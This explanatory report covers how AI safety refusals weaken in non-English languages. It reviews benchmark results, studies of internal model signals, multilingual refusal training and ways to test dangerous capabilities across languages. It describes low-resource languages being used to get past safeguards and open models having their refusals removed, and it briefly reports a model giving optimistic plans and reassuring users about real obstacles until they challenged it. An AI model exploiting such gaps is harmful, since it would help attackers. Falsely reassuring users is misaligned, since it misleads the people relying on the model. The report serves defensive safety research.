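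These tests also use single requests, and results can differ in longer conversations. For child safety, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single requests, but it behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of simulated conversations. Another Claude model plays the user in those conversations, following a description written by Anthropic's experts. To run similar conversations in Yoruba, a developer would need a simulated user that writes the way Yoruba speakers do and a grader who can follow the whole exchange.

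## How much safeguards weaken outside English, why, and what helps

In studies from 2026, the gap between refusal rates in English and in other languages ranged from 93 percentage points to below zero. The widest gap was for a small model tested in Somali, while some commercial models refused harmful requests more often in Bengali than in English. Much of the difference depends on how well the model handles the language and on whether the researchers counted a confused answer as a failure.

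### Small open-weight models

The largest losses are in small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three of them in 23 languages. They used 572 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones in each language, and GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

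| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 13.5% |

The last column doesn't show how often the models refused harmless requests. In Yoruba, Gemma refused 30.4% of them and Qwen refused 39.8%. Qwen refused only slightly more of the harmful Yoruba requests (43.5%), so whether a request was harmful made little difference. Such a model would be of little use to the microbiologist in Ibadan, and it would be almost as likely to answer someone with bad intentions.

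A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still not help with it. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested the same three models and a fourth, Aya 23 8B, on 100 harmful requests, each in English and Somali. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations himself. Every model also got a short English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear answers, which included gibberish, unrelated text and replies in the wrong language. Claude's own safeguards blocked it from grading 34 of the 800 answers, so Dahir graded those by hand.

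| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Harmful help, English | Harmful help, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 17% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Llama's refusal rate fell by 93 points, but its rate of harmful help rose by only 12. Aya gave harmful help less often in Somali than in English. When Dahir read the 30 Somali answers that counted as harmful help, he found only nine coherent passages, all from Gemma, the model with the best Somali. Gemma had the smallest refusal gap of the four models, and its Somali answers were probably the only ones that could have helped an attacker much.

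Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless requests in Somali. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, Llama and Aya 2% each, and Qwen none. Aya refused 34% of these harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones, so its refusals in Somali had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

The Somali set includes 15 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 15 about cyber attacks. The average refusal gap was 73 points for the weapons requests and 70 for the cyber ones. These samples are too small to compare the two subjects. If the answers followed the overall pattern, most of the missing refusals were replaced by confused text, which does not help an attacker.

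### Larger and commercial models

Safeguards weaken much less outside English in more capable models. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests models in ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. Grok 3 wrote scenarios set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Software translated the requests from English, and native speakers corrected the translations and labelled each request as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 2,500 answers from each tested model for risk handling and language quality. The table gives some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100.

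| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
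| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The first two models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service, and the other five are open-weight. The safety gap is about 2 points for Luna and 44 for Llama. Luna's lead may be slightly overstated because the judge comes from the same model family. Gemini has no such advantage, and its gap is only about 5 points.

The safety score covers both harmful and harmless requests, so it does not show how often each model gave dangerous help. Azime and colleagues found many cases of what they call "incidental non-assistance", in which a model failed to help only because its answer was incomplete or badly written. Like the Telugu answers in the joint exercise, these cases can make a model look safer than it is.

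Some commercial models have weaker safeguards in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration received 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, ten times each, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million answers.

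Claude models gave unsafe answers 2.3% to 4.4% of the time, depending on the configuration. The ranges were 2.9% to 3.0% for DeepSeek, 4.2% to 6.6% for GPT, 3.5% to 11.8% for Gemini and 5.3% to 28.1% for Grok. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations did worst in English, including all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude. Grok averaged 22.0% unsafe answers in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

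Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali because it did not understand the requests. Zhang and colleagues checked this by having another model look for answers that showed incomprehension. It found them in 2.2% of cases, and English remained 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language after a correction. However, the 22 configurations come from only a handful of models, and many of the 16 models are small, fast versions that newer ones have replaced. The result is good evidence that safety isn't always weaker outside English, but it doesn't show how today's flagship models behave.

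*IndicSafe* covers both kinds of model in 12 South Asian languages. Native speakers translated its 500 English prompts, which deal with subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health. A quarter of the prompts are harmless. Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3, Llama 4 and GPT-4o mini, each answered all 6,000 translated prompts. GPT-4o labelled 50.5% of the answers safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. Two older open-weight models had the highest unsafe rates, 49.5% for Qwen1.5 7B and 45.5% for Mistral 7B, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4o mini. Claude refused 27% of the prompts.

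The study's best-known figure is a cross-language agreement of 12.8%, the share of cases in which a model's answers to one prompt received the same label in all 12 languages. The figure sounds worse than it is. If each answer had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The disagreements also include switches from "safe" to "refusal", even when both are acceptable responses to a harmful prompt, and the judge's mistakes, which were fairly common. The unsafe rate in each language would be a better guide to risk than the agreement rate.

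### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model might refuse a request in English but not in another language. Each leads to different predictions and needs a different fix.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognise the harm | Harmful and harmless requests look alike inside the model | Better knowledge of the language |
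| The model recognises the harm but does not act on it | The requests look different inside the model, but refusals do not follow | A stronger link between recognition and refusal |
| The model learned to refuse in too few languages | Refusals improve when developers add languages to the training | Refusal training in more languages |
| The test or the judge is at fault | The gap shrinks when native speakers correct the test and grade the answers | A better test |

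Safeguards can weaken outside English for more than one reason at once. A model might detect that a request in Swahili is harmful but not refuse it, because its refusal training was mainly in English.

### Can bad tests explain the gap?

Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method from educational testing, item response theory, to separate the causes of an unsafe answer. They estimated the chance that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* as:

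P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in that language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, and γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds for every model. The last term, τ, is any further difficulty specific to one prompt in one language. The multiplier α is larger for prompts that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply.

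Suppose α is 1 and a model's safety exceeds a prompt's English difficulty by 3. The model would respond safely 95% of the time in English. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty and this prompt's translation adds 1.5 more, the rate falls to 73%. A test that reported only the 73% would not show how much of the drop came from the language in general and how much from this prompt's translation.

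Mistranslation can ruin individual questions, but it does not account for the general pattern on this test. If it caused most of the failures, poorly translated prompts should have high values of τ, but Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Some of the most extreme values came from severe mistranslations, which native speakers confirmed, while others came from accurate translations of ideas that fit the culture poorly. High values were most common in low-resource languages and for physical harms such as theft and weapons.

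Errors by the judge are harder to rule out. Two of the researchers graded 300 answers and agreed well with GPT-5.2 (kappa of 0.80 to 0.83). But native speakers checked only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali answers. For Swahili and Javanese, the graders relied on Google Translate, which may have hidden the kind of mistake they were looking for.

In the same data, models that refused requests involving one type of harm usually refused the others too, which suggests that refusal is largely one general behaviour. This pattern was strong on the main test but only borderline on a second set of prompts. It gives some reason to expect that a fix developed for one type of harm will help with others, but a developer would still need to check weapons requests separately.

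### Looking for recognition inside the model

A model's answers alone can't show whether it recognised a request as harmful, so Aziz and colleagues examined its activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. They averaged the activations for harmful and harmless requests separately in the ten high-resource languages, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to harmfulness. A new request's harmfulness score measures how far its activations point in that direction. By changing this signal and observing the model's answers, the team confirmed that the signal influences refusals.

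They then scored requests in the other 13 languages, including Khmer and Amharic. In most of these languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. The figure would be about 50% if the models could not recognise harm in those languages. It was above 85% even in some cases where the model refused under a quarter of the harmful requests.

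However, harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages, so a model that refuses only above a certain score would miss many of these requests. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the signal, refusals increased, and low-resource languages needed a bigger boost than high-resource ones.

These results show at least some recognition in the three models, but not that the models understood the requests well. There were unequal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so the two sets can't be matched pairs, and the signal may partly reflect subject matter. A model could detect a word for "bomb" without understanding what the user wants to know about bombs. On Global-MMLU, where guessing would give 25%, the models also scored only between 23% and 35% in four of the low-resource languages.

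By examining models' outputs, Azime and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing unsafe requests and responding to them safely. They first asked models to label requests as safe or unsafe. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6% in those languages on F1, a score that falls with both misses and false alarms. But when it had to answer the requests, it scored only 55.1 for safety. Poor writing probably explains part of that low score, since the model scored just 46.3 for language quality.

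### Where the studies conflict

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, also looked inside small open-weight models and reached a gloomier conclusion. Native speakers produced two versions of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, a literal translation and one adapted to local life. For each language, the team subtracted the average activations for safe requests from those for harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference, *r*(English), was present in the other language:

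retained share = [*r*(English) · *r*(other)] / [*r*(English) · *r*(English)] × 100

A result of 100% would mean that translated harmful requests moved the model as far in the English refusal direction as the English versions do. The table gives the results for the literal translations.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
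| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Llama in Swahili kept more than 10%. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models have no language-independent representation of harm in these languages.

Much of this is compatible with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, because even a small gap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests can reliably distinguish them. Suppose harmful requests score an average of 10 points above harmless ones in English but only 1 point above them in Twi, so that Twi retains 10% of the English gap. If the Twi scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group, a harmful request will still outscore a harmless one 92% of the time. But if the model refuses only requests that score more than 5 points above the harmless average, it will refuse almost nothing in Twi.

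This can't explain the negative values, which mean that harmful requests scored lower than safe ones, on average, along the English direction. Half the values in the table are negative, including those for Llama in Amharic and for Qwen2.5 in Amharic and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen2.5 models of about the same size in both languages and found that harmful requests scored higher far more often than chance would predict.

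The two teams used different requests and measured different signals. Oppong and colleagues derived their signal from English alone and reported it at the same layer, or stage of processing, in every model. Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages and, for each model, chose the layer where the signal most influenced refusals. Their combined signal affected refusals more than an English-only one did in Qwen and Gemma, and about as much in Llama. Running both measurements on the same requests and layers would be an easy way to find the cause of the disagreement.

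For now, Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence on the languages that both teams tested, because they changed the signal and observed the effect. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and warn that the measurements may be distorted because the models split Amharic words into so many fragments. But Aziz and colleagues did not test Twi or Hausa, and recognition may be weaker in those languages.

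The result may also depend on how a model is built. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studies Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and the major Indian languages. Such models send each piece of text through only a few of their many specialised parts. In Sarvam-30B, the signals for detecting harm and for refusing were almost completely unrelated at every layer. In such a model, a weak refusal signal would be little evidence of whether the model had detected the harm. Aziz and colleagues did not study mixture-of-experts or frontier models, and they caution that these may work differently.

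### Refusal training in more languages

Refusal training, which makes a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one, only partly carries over to other languages. *LSR* (2026) cites an earlier study in which training on human feedback cut harmful answers by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested which languages refusal training should include. The researchers started with two Llama 3.1 models that no longer refused most harmful requests and retrained them on four mixes of data. The data covered 12 European languages, with 2,889 examples per language. The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

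| Training | Examples | 8B, six larger languages | 8B, six smaller languages | 70B, six larger languages | 70B, six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
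| Meta's original model | not applicable | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

For the 70B model, the balanced mix was clearly best, and training only in English left more than ten times as many harmful answers in the smaller languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that the balanced mix was also best for the 8B model, but in their own figures all three other mixes, including English alone with a twelfth of the examples, did better in the smaller languages.

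The 8B model had a good result with English-only training, but it became much less likely to answer in the user's language, with drops of nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The balanced mix also made the 8B model less likely to answer in the user's language, while the 70B model almost always did so whichever training it received. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing a small model to keep to the user's language can make it less safe.

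A refusal in the wrong language may stop an attacker but be of little use to other users. GPT-OSS 20B, tested without retraining, gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time, but it nearly always refused with the same English sentence, whatever language the user wrote in. Someone who asked an innocent question in Latvian and received that sentence might not understand that the model had refused.

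The balanced mix had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage in the 70B model may come from the amount of training rather than the variety. But the mix without English was almost as large as the balanced one and left more than three times as many harmful answers in the smaller languages, which suggests that the amount of training isn't the only factor and that English examples are worth keeping.

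The team also trained the 8B model on one language at a time. English worked surprisingly well, leading to fewer harmful answers in seven of the 11 other languages than training in the language itself. Training in Latvian did much worse in other languages, with a harmful-answer rate of 35% in English compared with 8.1% in Latvian. Refusals carried over better between related languages. After training in Polish, the harmful-answer rate was 5.6% in Czech and 19.6% in Latvian. A developer that can't afford training examples in every language could therefore reasonably start with English and add one or two languages from each family.

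None of these languages is nearly as scarce online as Yoruba or Khmer. The smaller group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, and Polish counts as high-resource by the thresholds Aziz and colleagues used. The training examples were also all synthetic. The results are a fair guide for European developers but a weaker one for anyone working on African languages.

Retraining on the balanced mix hardly affected general knowledge, with average Global-MMLU scores falling by 0.3 points for the 8B model and 0.2 for the 70B model. Writing quality declined more. In a small test of 50 everyday tasks per language, the 8B model lost more fluency and correctness in the smaller languages than in the larger ones. The 70B model usually became more fluent but made more language errors, especially in the smaller languages.

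The published results do not include an over-refusal rate. This omission matters because the preferred answer in every training example was a refusal. A model trained this way could easily learn to refuse harmless questions that sound alarming, and testing it on exam questions and polite letters would not reveal this. A developer that copies the method should add harmless requests to both the training data and the test.

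Another option for small models is to translate the request into English and the answer back. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that this improved the writing in the 8B model's answers in the smaller languages, but made little difference for the 70B model. They measured writing quality, not safety, so a developer would still have to test whether refusals improve.

### Culturally adapted examples

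Azime and colleagues retrained two small models on requests from their African scenarios, each paired with a suitable response. The safe requests had helpful answers, so the models were not learning only to refuse. One model, Tiny Aya Earth, improved from 75.5% to 86.8% F1 at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages. It also produced fewer answers that failed because of bad writing, and more proper refusals or redirections.

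The other model, a 4B version of AfriqueQwen3.5, had mixed results. Its F1 rose from 41.8% to 82.0% on the English versions of the requests but changed less in African languages, and it became worse at naming the type of harm. The team also trained the models to state, before answering, whether a request was safe and which category it belonged to. This made Tiny Aya Earth's responses safer but AfriqueQwen's worse, even in English. The same data can help one model and harm another, so a developer should test each model after retraining it.

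It is unclear how much of the gain came from the cultural content, because Azime and colleagues did not compare their data with an equal number of plainly translated examples, which might have helped as much. Oppong and colleagues found little difference between literal and locally adapted requests. In Llama, for instance, the retained share in Swahili was 27.3% for literal requests and 27.7% for adapted ones. These studies give no strong reason to expect that locally adapted examples teach refusal better than translated ones.

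### Adjusting the signals inside a model

If a model's internal signal that a request is harmful is present but too weak, a developer may be able to strengthen it without retraining. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that reads the model's activations for each request. Their system strengthens the harmfulness signal when the classifier labels a request harmful and suppresses it when the classifier labels the request harmless. They calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, few enough for one native speaker to check in a day. The table gives averages across the six languages.

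| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after | Harmless requests refused, before | Harmless requests refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.3% | 90.8% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% | 48.0% | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 62.7% | 13.5% | 20.2% |

Gemma gained 20 points of protection while over-refusal rose by about one point, which most developers would accept. Qwen's results are harder to judge, particularly in Yoruba, where it went from refusing 43.5% of harmful requests to 87.2% but also refused 48.6% of harmless ones. Another method the team tested for comparison refused more than half of all harmless requests on average.

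Examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Without them, it became worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones than it had been before the intervention. Gemma and Qwen improved even when the classifier was trained only on high-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues report that the adjustment preserved the models' general ability, because their Global-MMLU scores stayed the same or rose slightly. But the models were already close to guessing on much of this test, so their scores had little room to fall. The rate at which they refused harmless requests is better evidence of the adjustment's drawbacks. The adjustment increased computing time by only 0.7% to 2.2%.

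A more permanent version of this repair would retrain only the parts of a model that matter most for refusals. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identifies internal pathways that carry safety signals in several languages at once. Updating a small fraction of the model's parameters along these pathways made it significantly safer outside high-resource languages and largely preserved its general capabilities. Both approaches require access to the model's internals, so developers and people who run open-weight models can use them, but a company that rents a closed model cannot.

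The best repair also depends on why a model still fails. Among the harmful requests that Gemma did not refuse after the adjustment, the classifier had misclassified 94% as harmless, so better calibration could fix most of them. For Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the remaining requests, but the model still did not refuse them, so fixing those cases may require retraining. Some of Qwen's responses may be harmless, because the judge recorded only whether the model refused, and Qwen often wrote nonsense when Dahir tested it in Somali.

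## Testing dangerous capabilities in languages other than English

A refusal test measures whether a model follows its developer's rules. Even a perfect score doesn't show how much the model knows about a pathogen. A dangerous-capability test measures what a person could achieve with the model's help if those rules failed, so testers usually run it on a version without safeguards. For weapons and advanced cyber attacks, the Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to measure uplift as well as compliance.

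### Uplift in a particular language

Uplift is the difference between two success rates, and both can change with the language:

uplift in a language = success rate with the model − success rate with the best other resources

The other resources are the ones people working in that language can actually use, such as search engines, textbooks, colleagues, translation software and, arguably, freely available AI models.

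Suppose testers give people the same difficult task in English and in another language.

| | With the model | Without the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Other language | 35% | 10% | 25 points |

The model performs worse in the other language but raises the success rate there by two and a half times as much, because people working in that language succeed much less often without it. A developer that compared only the success rates with the model, 40% in English and 35% in the other language, would think English was the greater concern. Uplift is higher in the other language whenever switching from English lowers the success rate without the model by more than the success rate with it. Here the rate without the model falls by 20 points and the rate with it falls by 5.

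Uplift is the part of the risk that a developer adds by releasing the model. It is not a full measure of risk, because English speakers with the model still succeed more often in this example, and more of them may be trying.

### How an English test can mislead

One problem is that people's access to scientific information depends on which languages they read. Someone with a basic science degree who reads only Amharic has far fewer textbooks and web pages to learn from than an English speaker with the same degree. Translation software narrows the difference, and most trained specialists read English, so the difference is probably largest for people with little training and weak English.

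A lack of good reference material in a language can also make a model less useful. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model gave optimistic plans and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. A person with no good reference book in their language may be unable to check a wrong quantity, so a low success rate without the model doesn't guarantee a large uplift with it.

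The other problem is that some technical knowledge exists mainly outside English, though the Forum doesn't estimate how much. A model might have learned a technique from Japanese technical journals and may well be able to explain it in English, but a test writer who reads only English wouldn't know to ask about it. A specialist who reads Japanese could fix part of this by writing some of the questions, even if the testers then put them to the model in English. The model might also give the most uplift to people who don't read Japanese, since Japanese readers could already find the technique in the journals.

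### The Forum's brief as a procedure

The Forum's brief of July 2026 lists considerations and leaves the protocol to developers, but they can be put in a workable order.

A developer would start with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, with what training and equipment, and for what purpose. It should also cover local conditions, such as how strictly a country controls laboratory materials. The threat model largely determines what the test contains. For example, if the imagined attacker works alone at home, the test would leave out tasks that need a specialised laboratory.

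The next step is to establish the baseline, meaning the resources, expertise, time and tools this person would have without the model. The Forum lists web-search and reference baselines for individual languages as future work, so for now a developer would probably have to build its own. The Forum also prefers studies of people carrying out tasks to fixed lists of questions and answers.

*Human uplift trials* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, describes one such study by Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet access, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. At that time, the institute listed no comparable trial for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI,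 DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

To repeat this in Indonesian, a developer would recruit Indonesian speakers, assign them to the two groups at random, and let the control group search and translate as they normally would. Because assignment is random, the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of the uplift in Indonesian. Comparing it with the English uplift is harder, because the Indonesian participants may have had different training from the English ones.

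Such trials also need many people. By the same standard as for comparing refusal rates, testers would need about 40 people per group to detect the 25-point uplift in the example above, and about 350 per group to detect the 10-point uplift in English. Showing that the two uplifts differ would take about 270 people in each of four groups, or more than 1,000 in total. A real trial could be smaller if testers graded plans on a scale, which gives more information than pass or fail. Still, with groups of eight to ten, they could detect only very large effects. Anthropic treats uplift trials as high-effort and may skip them for models that don't advance frontier capabilities, so a full trial in each of 20 languages is unlikely.

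The Forum recommends that native speakers who are also experts in the field write the tasks, try to get the most useful help out of the model, and grade the answers. It also suggests testing with people who have different levels of fluency and expertise, since a fluent specialist and an amateur who writes the language badly may get very different help from the model. Some tasks should include images, such as laboratory notes in the target language.

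The developer then runs the tasks on the model without safeguards and again on the finished product. If it tested only the product, a low score could mean either that the model didn't know the answer or that a safeguard blocked it. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, refusals lowered scores in red teaming (in which people deliberately try to obtain harmful help), uplift trials and some automated biology tests. The company therefore took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version, though that version also occasionally refused or underperformed on a small share of tasks.

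Leftover refusals like these could distort a comparison between languages. If a helpful-only model still refuses some tasks in English but almost none in Swahili, its English score will understate what it can do. Testers should count refusals separately in every language, even for a model that is supposed to have none.

The Forum also asks testers to distinguish answers that provide real help from answers that neither refuse nor help. Most of the Somali answers in Dahir's tests were of the second kind.

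Developers should keep the tasks private and replace them regularly, and a translation of an old English test doesn't count as a replacement. The Forum suggests publishing a datasheet that covers the threat model, the baseline, the context of the language, cultural assumptions and any restrictions on handling. Readers would see the method and the results for each language but not the tasks.

### Experts, export law and leaks

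Few people can write a test of dangerous capabilities in a language other than English. A developer that wanted two graders for each of three fields in ten languages would need 60 specialists, all fluent in the right language and cleared to read sensitive material. Pairing a biologist with a translator would widen the pool, but it would also mean showing the material to one more person. The translator might not notice a wrong technical term, and the biologist couldn't check the translation.

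Export-control law can rule out some qualified reviewers. The Forum warns that test questions and the technical content behind them may fall under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations or Export Administration Regulations, or similar rules elsewhere. These rules can limit who may see the material and in which countries. The best reviewer for a Farsi chemistry question may live in a country to which a US company can't legally send it. A developer may therefore need legal advice for each reviewer's country.

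The third obstacle is leakage. A good test item may contain details that would help an attacker, and every translator, online translation service and annotation platform that handles it is another place from which it could escape. A developer that pastes an item into a public translation website has disclosed it to another company. It can reduce this risk in several ways:

- Specialists can write items directly in the target language, so that no translator needs to see them.
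- Where translation is unavoidable, the developer can run translation software on its own isolated computers.
- Each reviewer can receive only the items they need, with a record of who opened what.
- Reviewers can work on the developer's machines, so that no copies remain elsewhere.

The first and third measures make it harder to compare languages, because separately written items differ and no reviewer sees the whole set. This drawback is probably worth accepting for the most sensitive material.

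Government institutes could help with all three obstacles. The Forum considers them natural partners because they can convene native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities. An institute could write test items in its own language, run them on a developer's model and report only the scores, so the items would never leave the country. The developer would have to trust the institute with a version of the model that has no safeguards. Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training.

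Evaluators can also use harmless tasks that need similar skills. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a partner paired five PhD biologists with people skilled in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an invented pathogen. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant specialists' work from that of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. A similar exercise in Portuguese or Hindi would probably raise far fewer legal and security problems than testing dangerous tasks directly. It would need a control group, because participants' opinions are a poor substitute. It also couldn't show how easily people find dangerous information without a model, since such information may be scarcer than harmless information.

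### Tests that developers and institutes have published

The Forum says public tests of weapons and cyber capabilities are especially concentrated in English, and its brief gives no example of a completed test in another language.

Anthropic's September card reports extensive biological, chemical and cyber tests, run largely without safeguards, but doesn't state the language of any of them. The table shows some of the results, with a judgement of how much each probably depends on language.

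| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Result | Probable effect of language |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the help they got with biology, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 | Large |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221 | Moderate |
| Designing RNA sequences from data | Above the 75th percentile of human participants | Small |
| Turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits | 245 of 250 attempts | Small |

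In the last two tests, the model works mostly with sequences or code after reading the instructions, so a Korean version would mainly show whether it understood the Korean instructions. The expert ratings depend on language more fundamentally, because a score of 0 means the model added nothing to textbooks and a simple web search. An expert who compared the same answer with the textbooks and web pages available in Amharic could reasonably score it higher.

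The ratings also show how hard it would be to compare languages with small panels. Two chemistry experts thought the model's help was comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. If the third had worked in Korean and the other two in English, the difference could easily have looked like an effect of language.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few published tests outside English. It covers two open models built by a group of public institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Before release, the team tested the models by hand in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The team classes Serbian as low-resource, although Ning and colleagues put it in their middle group.

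For weapons, the team imagined a moderately skilled attacker working at home. They left out biological weapons, which need special equipment, and nuclear weapons, whose parts are hard to obtain. They argued that such tests matter for frontier models but are not a primary concern for a medium-sized open one. They tested the release candidates in long conversations with a tester who pretended to have harmless reasons. They also tested versions whose refusals they had removed, which is important because anyone who downloads an open model can try to do the same.

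Without refusals, the models wrote realistic-looking instructions, but none that the team examined were enough on their own for someone to succeed at home, and none added to what is available on the web. Answers varied by language, and the models refused less often in Serbian. Xu and colleagues still judged the models safe to release. They rightly treated refusals and capability as separate questions, since weaker refusals in Serbian matter little if the model can't provide dangerous information.

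The evidence is thin in other respects. The team doesn't report the number of test cases or the results for each language, and it had no control group of people working without the model. It compared the answers with a shallow web search but doesn't say what language the search was in. If the search was in English, the comparison shows little uplift for an English reader but doesn't show how much someone who reads only Serbian might gain.

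The result also cannot be applied to stronger models. The larger Apertus model scores 66.6% on a 15-language version of Global-MMLU, while Fable 5.1 averages 94.0% over 42 languages. An outside security firm found that the Apertus models were of limited use for cyber attacks and well below other common open models.

The project's automated tests were less multilingual than its manual ones. Xu and colleagues ran toxicity tests in seven languages and red-teaming tests in eight, but ran WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyber attacks, only in English. Running it in the other four languages would have shown whether the models had less hazardous knowledge in the languages where they refused less often. The translations would have needed careful checking, but leakage would have been a smaller concern because WMDP is already public.

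The joint exercises by government institutes have a similar gap. The third round, which Seah and colleagues describe, included multilingual tests of fraud and data leaks and a separate part on cyber capability led by the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking challenges, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. They varied the randomness of the answers, the number of attempts, the length limit, the instructions and the tools, but not the language.

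Adding language as a variable would take fairly little extra work. The testers could translate the instructions without changing the challenges, and a program could check the hidden text as before. They would need several attempts per challenge, because a single run in Korean and another in English could differ by luck. On the easier of the two sets, one model solved 45 of the 79 challenges in some attempts but failed them in others. Seah and colleagues reported that the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

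### When an English result is enough

There is a serious case for testing only in English. If a model is strongest in English, its English result sets an upper limit on what it can do in other languages. Testing in one language also keeps the number of sensitive test items small and lets a developer have its limited number of experts work on one good test. An attacker who wants the model's best work can also use English, with translation software if necessary.

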